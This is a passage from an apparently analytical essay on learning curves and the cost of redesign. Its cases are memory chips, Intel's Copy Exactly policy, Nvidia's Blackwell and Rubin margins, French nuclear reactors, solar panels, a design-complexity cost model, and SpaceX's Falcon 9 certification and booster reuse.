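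Some of that gain did not depend on the chip makers' own production experience. Pillai (2013) attributes much of the progress in microprocessors to equipment companies such as ASML and Nikon, whose new machines let chip makers produce smaller transistors. A chip maker gets this benefit by buying the machine, though it still has to learn to use it.

### Experience from one memory generation to the next

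Irwin and Klenow studied dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory of most computers. They had quarterly prices and the shipments of 32 companies from 1974 to 1992 for seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Each generation held four times as many bits as the last.

The study had no cost data, so its cost figures are estimates based on the market price and each company's share of sales. In its model, a company with a larger share can hold the price further above its cost. Under the main assumption about how buyers respond to price, a company with 18% of the market has costs equal to 90% of the price.

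The cost of memory chips fell by an average of about 20% with each doubling of production experience. This average is more reliable than the figures for single generations. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for a steady trend over time, the average fell only to 18%, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1% and the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. These rates changed so much because output and time rise together, as they usually do in peacetime, which makes their effects hard to separate.

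A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made as from one a rival made. To measure learning across generations, Irwin and Klenow added the previous generation's output to a company's experience and estimated how much each older chip should count. A 4K chip counted for about 0.36 of a 16K chip, a setback of 64%, and a 256K chip counted for about 0.13 of a 1-megabit chip, a setback of 87%. In four other cases the older chips counted for almost nothing, and the estimate for the 64K chip was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

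Companies' entry into the market supports this finding. Seven newcomers began making DRAM with the 64K generation, while five established producers left. Only four of the 32 companies, including Texas Instruments, made all seven generations.

Chip makers may still have carried over more than these estimates suggest, because the method gives each company its own starting cost in each generation and would miss any general skill that lowered it. *Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) found "pervasive" learning between generations of EPROMs, memory chips that keep their contents without power. *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing* (Cabral and Leiblein, 2001) found that companies with production experience of one process were more likely to adopt the next, but that experience of older processes made no difference. This suggests that whatever chip makers carry forward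 goes out of date quickly, but it doesn't show how much cost the experience saves, because a company can adopt a process without running it cheaply.

### When a new memory chip becomes cheaper per bit

A new memory chip can lower the cost per bit even if its maker loses nearly all its production experience, provided the chip holds enough extra bits. Quadrupling the bits at the same cost per chip cuts the cost per bit by 75%. By the break-even formula for a single change, that saving offsets a 98.7% setback in experience on an 80% curve, from the first unit.

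The crossover is easier to see in terms of yield. Suppose an old chip has a yield of 90% and costs $1. The wafer space for it therefore costs 90 cents. A new chip takes up the same space and holds four times as many bits, but after the first million its yield is only 10%, so each working chip costs $9. The same number of bits on old chips would cost $4. The new chip matches that when

yield of new chip = yield of old chip × relative cost of wafer space ÷ relative number of bits

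Here the threshold is 90% × 1 ÷ 4, or 22.5%. The new generation becomes cheaper per bit while more than three-quarters of its output is still scrap. Improving the old chip's yield further hardly matters, because even a perfect yield would raise the threshold only to 25%.

If the new chip's cost falls 20% with each doubling of output, it drops from $9 to $4 after about 12 million chips. Not counting the extra cost of the first million chips, the company has recovered the extra cost of its early production by the time it has made about 34 million.

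The result is sensitive to the cost of wafer space. If the new chip is 50% larger and each unit of area costs 20% more to process, the chip initially costs $16.20. It needs a yield of about 40% to match the old chip's cost, which it reaches only after about 77 million chips. A company with a small share of the market might not make that many before the next generation arrives.

### Keeping the process the same

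The two generations need the same engineers, though the example treats them as separate. Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that a new process slows learning on existing ones because engineers are moved to debug the new one. The car plant had the same problem when it introduced new models. The slowdown matters to a chip maker because the old chips still bring in most of the revenue while the new process is starting up.

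Hatch and Mowery argue that yields rise because engineers deliberately work to improve them, not simply because the factory makes more chips. Some of what the engineers learn applies only where they learned it, so a company loses part of that knowledge when it moves a new process from the development line to a factory.

Intel repeatedly suffered this loss. Its yields fell with each new process or product and then recovered, and the company called this dip on its charts the "Intel U." With the 1.0-micron process, the second and third factories altered the equipment and recipes to suit their own methods and took months to catch up with the first. Gasser (1998), in *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, blames "uncontrolled engineering innovation" for limiting output in that generation. With the 0.8-micron process, a reliability fault delayed a new factory by three months, and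 its yields took about a year to catch up.

For the next process, at 0.5 microns, Intel adopted a policy called Copy Exactly. Chris McDonald, an Intel manager, explains in the company's journal that engineers had to copy everything that might affect the process, down to the diameter of the pipes and the number of bends in them. They could depart from the original only if copying was physically impossible or a change offered an overwhelming advantage. They then compared the new line with the development line at four levels:

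1. the gases, temperatures, pressures and power going into each machine
2. the result of each step, such as the thickness of a film
3. test structures built from several steps
4. the finished chips

If one level did not match, the engineers had to find out why. They could not compensate by adjusting another setting, because that might upset something nobody was measuring.

Many engineers disliked the policy because they had been trained and rewarded to make improvements. In a talk published by STVP (2024), Stanford's entrepreneurship programme, the Intel chief who introduced the policy recalls that the 21 people at one meeting wanted to vote on it. He agreed, but told them he had 22 votes, enough to outvote them all.

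Copy Exactly restricts changes to the manufacturing process but not to the product. A chip's design reaches the factory as a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print the circuit onto the wafer with light. When Intel moved a product between three factories that ran the same process, it had to check the masks but did not otherwise have to requalify the product. A new design can therefore use much of the experience built into an existing process. Intel could also improve the process, but all the sites had to adopt each improvement together, normally within a week or on an agreed schedule.

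McDonald reports that two new factories matched the development line's yields on the 0.5-micron process, and that all three then improved together. Because the lines differed so little, engineers needed only a week to trace a subtle fault in the metal wiring of some chips to a typing error in a recipe.

This is Intel's own account of its success, and its charts show relative rather than actual yields. But Hatch and Mowery provide some independent support. They found that companies introduced new processes more successfully when they used the same equipment in development and manufacturing, kept the two sites close together and had facilities dedicated to development.

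Copy Exactly preserves experience when a process moves between factories but does little to carry it from one process to the next. Each process still starts at a low yield on the development line, though on few wafers, much as NUMMI worked through early problems on pilot cars. McDonald warns against applying Copy Exactly during development, when engineers need freedom to experiment.

### Nvidia's Blackwell processors

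Nvidia designs its processors and pays other companies to make them. Its suppliers do much of the relearning, and Nvidia bears the cost through the prices it pays and the defective parts it writes off. Nvidia doesn't publish unit costs, so the nearest public measure is gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. Gross margin also changes with Nvidia's prices and product mix.

Nvidia's Blackwell processors, the successors to Hopper, had yield problems before they reached volume production. Nvidia disclosed in August 2024 that it had changed a mask to improve the yield (quoted in The Next Platform, 2024). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the change did not alter the chip's functions, according to Fierce Sensors. A sensible design freeze allows engineering changes of this kind.

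Nvidia also wrote down the value of low-yielding Blackwell material. Heise's *Nvidia cracks 30 billion US dollars, but admits Blackwell problems* reports that gross margin, excluding some costs, fell from 78.9% to 75.7% in one quarter. On revenue of about $30 billion, that decline is worth roughly $1 billion. If the product mix also changed, the write-down accounts for only part of the decline.

The table shows Nvidia's margin under standard accounting rules in selected quarters. The figures come from Fortune (2024), Nvidia (2025), Nvidia (2026) and Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026).

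| Quarter ending | Gross margin | Stage of production |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 75.1% | mostly Hopper, with Blackwell samples |
| October 2024 | 74.6% | last quarter before the planned Blackwell ramp-up |
| July 2025 | 72.4% | Blackwell in volume |
| October 2025 | 73.4% | Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded version, in full production |
| April 2026 | 74.9% | Blackwell Ultra |
| July 2026 | 75.0% | last quarter before Rubin shipments |
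| October 2026 | 74.8% | first Rubin shipments |
| January 2027 | 71–72% (forecast) | Rubin shipments growing |

Between July 2024 and July 2025, Nvidia's cost of goods rose from 24.9 to 27.6 cents per dollar of revenue, an increase of 11%. By July 2026 it was back to 25 cents. Relearning would produce this pattern, but so would introducing a product with more expensive parts and later raising its price. Even if relearning caused the whole increase, 11% is small compared with the gain in performance. Nvidia claims that Blackwell processes ten times as much per megawatt as the previous generation. Power is only part of the cost of computing, but a much smaller gain would still outweigh an 11% rise in cost.

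Nvidia switched production to Blackwell Ultra quickly in the summer of 2025. It sells the processors in racks, cabinets that hold many of them along with their wiring and cooling. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, called the move to the new GB300 rack "seamless" in remarks quoted by Wccftech. Factories converted in late July and early August and were soon back at full speed, making about 1,000 racks a week. The short changeover suggests that much of the assembly work, and the suppliers' experience with it, carried over from the earlier Blackwell racks.

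Nvidia has more reason to avoid delay than to avoid a temporary rise in unit cost. In the quarter to October 2025, its data-centre business took in about $3.9 billion a week. At the company's average margin, losing one week's sales would have cost as much gross profit as a five-percentage-point fall in margin over the quarter. Nvidia might have recovered some of those sales later, but a rack design that suppliers already know how to build is worth keeping even if a new one would be slightly cheaper to build.

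### Vera Rubin

The next platform, Vera Rubin, began shipping in August 2026, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars*. Nvidia had designed six chips to work together in it, a much larger change than Blackwell Ultra, but Rubin still brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports Nvidia's statement that its largest cloud customers had Rubin systems running in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. The customers had evidently learned something about installing such racks that still applied, but we can infer little from this about the cost of making them.

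Relearning appears to have cost Nvidia little in that quarter. Its margin fell by 0.2 points. ETV Bharat's *Nvidia Earnings Report* (2026) puts the fall at 0.1 points and attributes it to lower margins on the first Rubin systems. If margins on everything else stayed at 75.0%, a 0.2-point fall implies a margin of about 73.8% on Rubin. The difference is roughly $230 million on $20 billion of Rubin sales, and relearning is only one of its possible causes.

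Nvidia expects a larger fall in the following quarter, to 71–72%. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*, an analyst's note from August, attributes this fall to higher memory costs. Nvidia had already forecast it by then, before Rubin had shipped in volume. Relearning is not the main cause, because Nvidia's margin would still be 73.8% if all its sales were Rubin at the margin estimated for Rubin's first quarter. The effect of relearning would also fade as output grows, whereas Nvidia expects margins to fall as Rubin shipments increase.

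Memory became more expensive because of supply and demand, not because Nvidia or its suppliers had lost production know-how. By October 2026 Nvidia had committed to $390 billion of future purchases, up from $279 billion three months earlier, mostly because of long-term contracts for memory. It expects its margin to recover to 72–73% in the next financial year. Futurum Group expects the margin to recover as prices adjust, so customers would pay part of the increase in memory costs.

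Prices for computing in 2026 were an especially poor guide to production costs. Kress told investors that customers renewing leases on Hopper processors had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate, although Nvidia had since released two newer generations. Rental rates for Blackwell Ultra had risen by more than 60% since its introduction. Over roughly the same months, the price of AI output, which companies sell by the token (a short piece of text), fell by nearly 60%. An experience curve based on rental prices would show costs rising with output, while one based on token prices would show them falling steeply, even though both prices are for work done on the same machines.

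## Nuclear reactors and solar panels

Successive chips are hard to compare because each one does more than the last. Power technologies are easier to compare, because a watt of generating capacity is worth about the same whichever model of reactor or panel supplies it. Engineers repeatedly redesigned both reactors and solar panels in the late twentieth century, so redesign alone cannot explain why French reactors more than doubled in cost per watt between 1980 and 2000 while solar panels became 96% cheaper between 1980 and 2012.

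### What repeating a reactor design saves

*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013; journal version 2015) compared American and French reactors using 128 observations. It measured overnight cost, which leaves out interest, as if the plant had been built in a single night. In 2010 euros, the French cost rose from €920 per kilowatt for two reactors completed in 1980 to €2,200 for two completed in 2000. The American cost rose from €600 in 1972 to €8,500 for the most expensive reactor, completed in 1989. American costs also varied widely among reactors completed in the same year, from €2,000 to €6,250 in 1986.

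To find out which kinds of experience lowered cost, they counted earlier reactors in four groups, based on whether each was the same model as the new reactor and whether it had the same architect-engineer, the firm that manages construction and coordinates the contractors. They estimated cost and construction time together because delays add to cost, but an owner may also pay extra to finish sooner.

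Only experience with the same model and the same architect-engineer significantly reduced cost. The effect follows a power law with an exponent of 0.124, which implies a saving of about 8% with each doubling of cumulative output, or a progress ratio of 92%. On that curve, the eighteenth reactor of a series costs 30% less than the first. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel describe the effect as a 12.4% saving on the second unit, but this treats the exponent as a percentage.

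Experience with other reactor models did not reduce cost and was associated with longer construction. Construction also took longer when a country was building many different models at once. However, averages for six countries show that standardisation alone was not enough to make construction fast. On an index where 1 means that every reactor under construction is the same model, Britain averaged 0.86 and Japan 0.34, yet British reactors took an average of 8.6 years to build and Japanese ones 4.1.

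### The French programme

France had good conditions for making reactors cheaper. The state-owned utility EDF ordered them in bulk, managed the construction itself and changed the design only between large orders. *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) nevertheless estimates that the last reactors cost about 3.5 times as much per kilowatt as the first, after adjusting for inflation.

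The first 34 reactors were 900-megawatt units based on an American design by Westinghouse. The next 20 produced 1,300 megawatts, and 12 of them had more French components. The last four, called N4, had a new French design and produced about 1,500 megawatts. Average construction time doubled from 63 months in the first series to 126 months for the N4. Grubler thinks the N4 was so different that its builders could use little of what they had learned.

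Grubler had no accounts for individual reactors, so he divided EDF's total spending in each year among the reactors under construction, using assumptions about how spending rises and falls during a project. France's public audit office published actual construction costs in 2012, and Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2013), in *Revisiting the Nuclear Power Construction Costs Escalation Curse*, used these figures to correct his estimate. They found that costs rose by 4.6% a year, compared with 5.8% on Grubler's figures, but fell as EDF built more reactors of the same size and type.

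Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also say that cost rose by a factor of only about 1.5 between the first and last units. This is hard to reconcile with their annual rate, which would produce that increase in nine years. The costs that Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel report for 1980 and 2000 differ by a factor of 2.4. Grubler probably overestimated the increase, but its size depends on which reactors are compared.

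Lost experience can explain only part of the rise in reactor costs, because losing all of it would only raise costs back to those of the first unit. If EDF had built 18 identical reactors and then forgotten everything, the next one would have cost 43% more than the eighteenth but no more than the first. The later reactors actually cost more than the first because the designs were more expensive to build or because conditions had changed.

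Savings from repetition may have hidden part of the rise in French reactor construction costs. Berthélemy, in *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors?*, finds that the underlying trend looks steeper after allowing for series production, reactor size and the extra cost of first units.

### Why later reactors cost more

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel found that innovation was associated with higher costs. Reactors cost about 14% more when the national stock of nuclear patents was 10% larger. They attribute this to safety research, which made plants safer but more complicated. The result is based on the patent histories of only two countries, so it could reflect other things that changed over the same years, although they allowed for a time trend.

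Grubler gives safety a much smaller role. He blames EDF's preference for larger units, the equipment industry's wish to supply more French components, and the French atomic energy commission's pursuit of technological leadership. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque find that reactors with better safety records cost more, which supports the safety explanation, but they give more weight to rising French wages and larger reactors.

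The effect of size is disputed too. In the combined American and French data, a 10% larger reactor cost about 5% less per kilowatt, after allowing for its longer construction time. In the French data alone, larger reactors cost more per kilowatt. But EDF introduced new technology whenever it moved to a larger size, so the effect of size cannot be separated from the effect of new technology in the French data.

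American builders also had to change reactors that were already under construction. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* describes a study by Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) that attributed 72% of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision. The study linked this rise to falling labour productivity, caused partly by design changes that the nuclear regulator required during construction. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel estimate that American construction times were about 31% longer after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but they found no significant change in French times.

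The setback formula leaves out the cost of changing a half-finished unit. Workers may have to wait for new drawings or remove equipment they have just installed. Bomber factories could hold most changes for the next production block, but a reactor takes years to build, so waiting for the next one may mean operating a plant that fails to meet current safety rules.

The French reactor at Flamanville shows how expensive the first unit of a new design can be. ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025) reports that EDF expected the reactor to cost €3.2 billion and take 54 months. By 2025 it had cost more than €23 billion and taken 17 years, and was still not running at full power. According to ITIF, the first lesson the French drew was to make reactors easier to build, with fewer and simpler components.

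Most of this evidence comes from a small part of the world's nuclear industry. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* notes that the main earlier cost studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010.

### Why solar panels became cheaper

A solar panel, or module, is a set of silicon cells connected behind glass. Module costs have fallen by about 20% with each doubling of cumulative capacity since the 1970s. This is an experience curve, since manufacturers kept redesigning the cells and the equipment that made them. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) investigated why costs fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars.

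They began with an equation for the cost of a module. In simplified form it is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) ÷ (watts per module × yield)

Plant costs include labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. Kavlak and colleagues then calculated how much of the fall came from each variable.

| Variable | 1980 | 2012 | Share of cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight converted to electricity | 8% | 15.2% | 23% |
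| Other materials, cost per unit of area (1980 = 100) | 100 | about 15 | 21% |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $26 | 16% |
| Silicon used per unit of wafer area (1980 = 100) | 100 | 16 | 14% |
| Area of each wafer | 90 cm² | 243 cm² | 11% |
| Annual output of a typical plant | 1 MW | 1,000 MW | 11% |
| Yield | 75% | 95% | 7% |

A remaining cost factor offset the reduction by 4%. The shares are averages over a period when everything was changing at once. The improvement in efficiency alone would have cut the cost per watt by 47%. But doubling the power of a $300 module saves more per watt than doubling the power of a $30 one, so efficiency gains saved less as the other improvements made modules cheaper.

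Several of these variables reflect changes to the cell itself. Manufacturers treated its surfaces to reduce the loss of electric current, added coatings that reflected less light and roughened the wafers. They also cut wafer thickness from 0.5 to 0.18 millimetres. New wire saws wasted less silicon, although slicing the ingots still wasted about half of it.

Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the total cost reduction to public and private research, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning by doing. Plant size accounted for 8% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 and 36% of the fall between 2001 and 2012, which was much smaller in dollars.

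The 7% figure for learning by doing depends on a narrow definition, which covers only small improvements from repeated, routine production. Kavlak and colleagues assign only the rise in yield to this category and count work on an experimental production line as research. If all the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use came from routine production instead, learning by doing would account for about 32% and research for about 34%. In Jefferson's figures for aircraft, operators' own learning also accounted for less than half of the improvement, but much of the rest came from tooling and engineering changes that Kavlak and colleagues might classify as research.

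Although repetition accounted for little of the saving, growing sales still helped cut costs by paying for larger factories and giving companies a reason to spend on research. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies to expand the market contributed about 60% of the cost reduction through these routes, assuming that private companies were responsible for half the benefit of research. Solar manufacturers also benefited from the chip industry's work, because until the mid-2000s they mostly used silicon that chip makers had rejected.

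The redesigns probably caused some relearning. Larger wafers can lower yields, for instance. But average yield rose from 75% to 95% while wafers became larger and thinner, so any losses were temporary or small compared with the gains. The study compares only three years (1980, 2001 and 2012), so it would not show brief falls in yield at individual factories.

### A cost curve made by redesign

Most explanations of the learning curve start with people or factories doing the same job repeatedly. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues show mathematically in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009, final version published 2011) that design changes can produce the same curve.

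In their model, a product consists of components, each with its own cost. A component can be a part or a step in the manufacturing process. Changing one component also changes a fixed number of others that depend on it. Improvement then proceeds by trial and error:

1. Choose a component at random.
2. Give that component, and every component that depends on it, a new random cost.
3. Add up the new costs of this group.
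4. Keep the change if the total is lower than before, and otherwise return to the old design.

Suppose a product's casing and power supply cost $20 each, and a new casing always requires a new power supply. An engineer tries a casing that costs $8 with a power supply that costs $30. The total falls from $40 to $38, so the company keeps the change. The engineer then tries a $5 casing that needs a $37 power supply. The casing is cheaper, but the total rises to $42, so the company rejects the change.

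Improvements become harder to find as costs fall, especially when a change affects many components. If each new component is equally likely to cost any amount from nothing to $100, the chance that a random redesign lowers the cost is easy to calculate.

| Components affected by each change | Chance of success when each costs $20 | Chance of success when each costs $10 | Cost remaining when the number of attempts doubles |
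|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 71% |
| 3 | 3.6% | 0.45% | 79% |

Halving the costs halves the chance of success when a change affects one component. It divides the chance by four when a change affects two components, and by eight when it affects three. Successful changes cut the group's cost by the same average proportion at every stage, so each further halving of cost takes two, four or eight times as many attempts as the one before. The result is a power law:

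cost ∝ (number of attempts)^(−1/(γd))

Here d is the number of components that each change affects, including the one chosen, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of a single component (γ is 1 in the example). If γd is 3, cost falls by about 20% each time the number of attempts doubles, which is close to the slope often reported for real products.

The total number of components affects how soon this pattern begins but not its long-run slope. A product with hundreds of nearly independent parts can therefore improve faster than one with ten closely linked parts. When some components have more links than others, the slowest to improve eventually makes up most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues find that if only one component limits the product's improvement, cost stays level for long periods and then drops suddenly when a rare attempt succeeds.

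In this model, a complete design freeze would stop cost from falling. This need not contradict Abernathy and Wayne, because a factory can fix the product and keep changing the steps that make it. McNerney and colleagues give the example of replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt. A fixed product may even make such changes easier, because an engineer who moves a machine doesn't have to allow for new parts. Freezing one part of the system can reduce the number of links that affect improvements to the rest.

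### Costs that the model leaves out

The model assumes that a new design reaches its final cost at once, with no relearning, changeover cost or charge for failed attempts. Adding relearning would change which redesigns are worth keeping. The first accepted change in the example saves 5%, from $40 to $38. If the factory has already made 1,000 units on an 85% curve and the new components start with a 50% setback, the first pair would cost about $44.70. Under asymptotic recovery, the new design would become cheaper than the old one only after about 1,500 more units, and paying back the early losses would take longer.

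A company that wanted to avoid this cost would reject many small improvements. Relearning also makes a highly linked design worse than it is in the model, because changing one component requires changing others, which makes experience with those components less useful too.

In other ways the model is too pessimistic. In the model, engineers try designs at random and learn nothing from failure, whereas real engineers use scientific knowledge and past results. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises models of this kind for ignoring the exchange between science and technology. The model also fixes which components depend on each other, although an engineer can improve a product by removing a dependency, for example by giving two parts a standard connection so that either can change without the other.

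Cumulative output is only a rough measure of the number of attempts to improve a design. A manufacturer could make a million units without trying anything new, or test a hundred designs in a laboratory before making one. McNerney and colleagues mention research spending, investment and time as other possible measures. The model predicts cost from attempts, so it does not predict savings from output that involves no experiments.

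Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested whether linked components slow improvement. They searched patents in 27 fields of technology for six keywords that tend to signal conflicts or side effects between components, such as "prevent" in a passage about a leaking capacitor. Fields with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the rate of improvement and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, so the measure accounts for about 31% of the variation. This supports the prediction only loosely, because the same words can describe problems unrelated to links between components.

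### Number of units and links between parts

Reactors and solar panels differ in how many units are made and how their parts are linked. A typical solar module factory made about 3.35 million modules in 2012, while France built 58 large reactors in three decades. A panel maker can test a new coating on a few cells and drop it if it fails, but a reactor builder may wait ten years for the results of a new design and must keep the reactor even if it proves expensive.

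Changes to a reactor also tend to affect more of the design than changes to a solar panel do. A larger reactor needs different pumps, pipes, foundations and safety systems, which all have to work together. Many changes to solar cells affect later production steps too, but the finished panel can usually connect to the same kind of equipment. This difference is plausible, but no study cited here measures it by counting the links between parts in both products.

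In McNerney and colleagues' model, cost cannot rise because every change that makes the product more expensive is rejected. Reactor builders could not reject a safety feature that a regulator required, and EDF chose the N4 partly for reasons other than cost. Panel makers were freer to reject expensive designs. This difference helps explain why nuclear costs rose, whereas too few attempts or too many links between components would explain only why they did not fall.

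## Falcon 9 and Tesla's Optimus robot

A rocket company can fly an altered design within months, whereas reactor builders may have to wait a decade to learn whether a new design is cheaper. SpaceX redesigned its Falcon 9 repeatedly while customers were already paying for launches. In 2018 it settled on one version, which it has since flown about 650 times. Tesla, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, also runs SpaceX, began producing its humanoid robot Optimus in October 2026 and expects to keep changing the hardware.

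### From the first Falcon 9 to Block 5

Falcon 9 has two stages. The first stage, or booster, now usually lands and flies again, while the upper stage is lost on every flight.

| Version | Launches | In service | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1.0 | 5 | June 2010 to March 2013 | – |
| v1.1 | 15 | September 2013 to January 2016 | 13.5 metres taller and about half as heavy again |
| Full Thrust | 36 | December 2015 to June 2018 | colder, denser propellants for more engine power |
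| Block 5 | 650 by late November 2026 | since May 2018 | more than 100 upgrades, many to make reuse easier |

SpaceX made its biggest changes when it had little production experience to lose. On an 85% curve, a redesign that sends production back to unit 1 after five rockets must cut the first-unit cost by 34% to break even on the next rocket. After 56 rockets, the number launched before Block 5 replaced the older versions, the required cut is 61%. The rocket's diameter never changed, so SpaceX may have been able to keep some of its tooling.

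As with memory chips, each new version of the Falcon 9 had more capacity. Its maximum payload to low Earth orbit, when SpaceX does not try to recover the booster, rose from 10.4 tonnes in the first version to 22.8 tonnes in the current one. If the cost of a launch stayed the same, this increase would cut the cost per kilogram by 54%.

Accidents forced some of the redesign. Spaceflight Now's *New helium tank for SpaceX crew launches still waiting to fly* describes two failures involving the high-pressure helium tanks in the upper stage. In June 2015, a strut holding one of the tanks broke in flight, and the rocket and its cargo were lost. In September 2016, a rocket exploded on the launch pad, probably because oxygen had frozen in a gap in a tank's wall and ignited. SpaceX first changed its fuelling procedure and then redesigned the tank to remove a fault that a design freeze in 2015 would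 have left in place.

Block 5 had stronger engines, better heat shielding and new landing legs. Earlier boosters had flown at most twice, but Musk said a Block 5 booster should fly ten or more times without refurbishment, according to SpaceNews. SpaceX also designed Block 5 to be easier to manufacture and to meet NASA and Air Force requirements.

### NASA's seven flights

Before SpaceX could carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA, the agency had to certify the rocket and capsule. GAO's *NASA Commercial Crew Program* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors, describes certification as NASA's process for ensuring that each contractor's system meets the agency's requirements. NASA asked for seven successful Falcon 9 launches in the configuration that would carry the crew.

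Preserving a test record is a different reason to freeze a design from the one Abernathy and Wayne gave. A manufacturer that changes one part of a product keeps most of its experience in making the rest. A test record can lose more of its value, because the new part may fail in a way that earlier flights could not reveal, or may affect parts that worked before.

NASA applied the rule strictly. The first Block 5 launch, in May 2018, did not count because the rocket lacked the redesigned helium tanks, although Klotz reports in *First Falcon 9 Block 5 Doesn’t Count For Commercial Crew Certification* that it had more than 100 other upgrades. NASA still expected to learn from the early Block 5 flights, but it would start counting only when the new tanks flew. In the setback formula, this means that changing one component cancelled the whole record.

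Main Engine Cut Off's *NASA’s Launch Vehicle “Stable Configuration” Double Standard* (2018), a commentary on a congressional hearing, says the requirement grew out of concern about how often SpaceX changed the rocket. At the hearing, Patricia Sanders, who chaired NASA's safety advisory panel, said seven was "not a totally random number." She said there was some statistical evidence for it, and that NASA also needed a number it could reach in a reasonable time.

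Seven successful flights are weak evidence of reliability by themselves. If each launch has the same independent chance of success, a rocket that fails one time in ten will still complete seven flights without a failure 48% of the time. With 95% confidence, seven straight successes rule out only success rates below about 65%. Showing a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take 299 flights without a failure. NASA therefore had to rely mostly on tests, inspections and the data from each flight, and the stable configuration made those data easier to apply to the next flight.

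The freeze was short because SpaceX launched often. It completed 28 successful launches between January 2017 and late May 2018, and at that rate seven flights take about four months. A rocket that flies twice a year would need three and a half years. The first version of Falcon 9 could not have qualified, because SpaceX replaced it after five flights.

Main Engine Cut Off objects that NASA did not hold Boeing to the same rule. Boeing planned to launch its crew capsule on an Atlas V, which had a long and successful history, but with a second engine added to the upper stage. A two-engine version of that stage had last flown in 2002, on an earlier Atlas. Boeing planned to carry astronauts on the altered rocket's second flight. NASA may have had good reasons to trust the older rocket, but it evidently counted some of Atlas's record despite the change. Engineers have to judge how much of a test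 record still applies after a design change, just as estimators have to judge the size of a setback.

The rule can also discourage safety improvements. A company that discovers a minor fault on the sixth flight must choose between fixing it and finishing the count. After certification, NASA and SpaceX distinguished between small and large changes. According to remarks quoted in Wccftech's *SpaceX Certified By NASA To Fly Humans To Space*, a "big block upgrade" to the rocket or capsule would make them revisit the certification, but flying a used booster would not. SpaceX could therefore keep its approval while it learned how often a booster could fly, the source of most of the remaining savings.

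### What reuse does to the learning curve

Reusing boosters saves money because the company builds fewer of them, but this also gives the factory less production experience. Suppose a company flies each booster ten times instead of once. It builds a tenth as many, and on an 85% curve each one costs about 72% more than it would at the higher output. The booster cost per flight still falls by 83%. To save as much through production experience alone, the company would need almost 11 doublings of cumulative output. These figures leave out the cost of recovering and refurbishing the booster and the smaller payload it can carry when it has to land, but those would have to be very large to outweigh the savings.

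SpaceX has made this trade on a large scale. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, reports about 650 orbital launches by March 2026. More than 540 of them used a previously flown booster, so only about 110 used a new one. One booster had been reflown 34 times. Upper stages are better for measuring a learning curve because SpaceX has to build a new one for every flight, but the company does not report what they cost.

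### Launch rate and cost since 2018

SpaceX launched 56 Falcon 9s in the eight years before it retired the older versions, then 650 of the Block 5 version in eight and a half years. One of the 650 failed. The earlier versions had one failure and one partial failure in flight, and another rocket exploded on the launch pad. The improvement is consistent with the case for keeping a design stable, but SpaceX had also fixed the causes of its early accidents and gained experience operating the rocket.

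The filing has the best public figures on cost, but they do not include a cost per launch.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon launches | 96 | 134 | 165 |
| Launches of SpaceX's own Starlink satellites | 63 | 89 | 122 |
| Other launches | 33 | 45 | 43 |
| Cost of revenue, space business | $1,669 million | $1,541 million | $1,352 million |

SpaceX books the cost of Starlink launches in its internet business, so the last row leaves out the cost of most launches. Dividing that row by all launches, which gives a fall from $17 million to $8 million a launch, is therefore a mistake. Dividing it by only the non-Starlink launches gives a fall from $51 million to $31 million, but this is not a launch cost either, because the row also includes the cost of flying capsules to the space station and doing development work for the government.

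SpaceX attributes the lower costs mainly to reuse. Depreciation, the yearly charge for using up equipment such as boosters, fell by $80 million in 2024 and $240 million in 2025. If the 2025 saving came entirely from the 43 launches outside Starlink, it was about $5.6 million per launch. Part of that saving may be due to accounting. New Space Economy points out that SpaceX must choose how many flights to spread a booster's cost over, and a higher number lowers the reported cost of each flight even if nothing has changed in production or launch operations.

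Switching to reuse also cost SpaceX money. In 2025 it set aside $51 million more for surplus and obsolete stock, mainly because it needed fewer rocket and spacecraft parts.

The cost of a launch can't be inferred from its price, because a company with few strong competitors can keep its savings instead of passing them on to customers. The advertised price of a launch rose from about $70 million in 2024 to $74 million in 2026, while SpaceX reports that the average price its customers paid was roughly flat in 2025. *SpaceX IPO* (Kasaboski, Baugh and Taylor, 2026), an analysis of the company's filing, concludes that the filing leaves important questions about the cost structure of launches unresolved.

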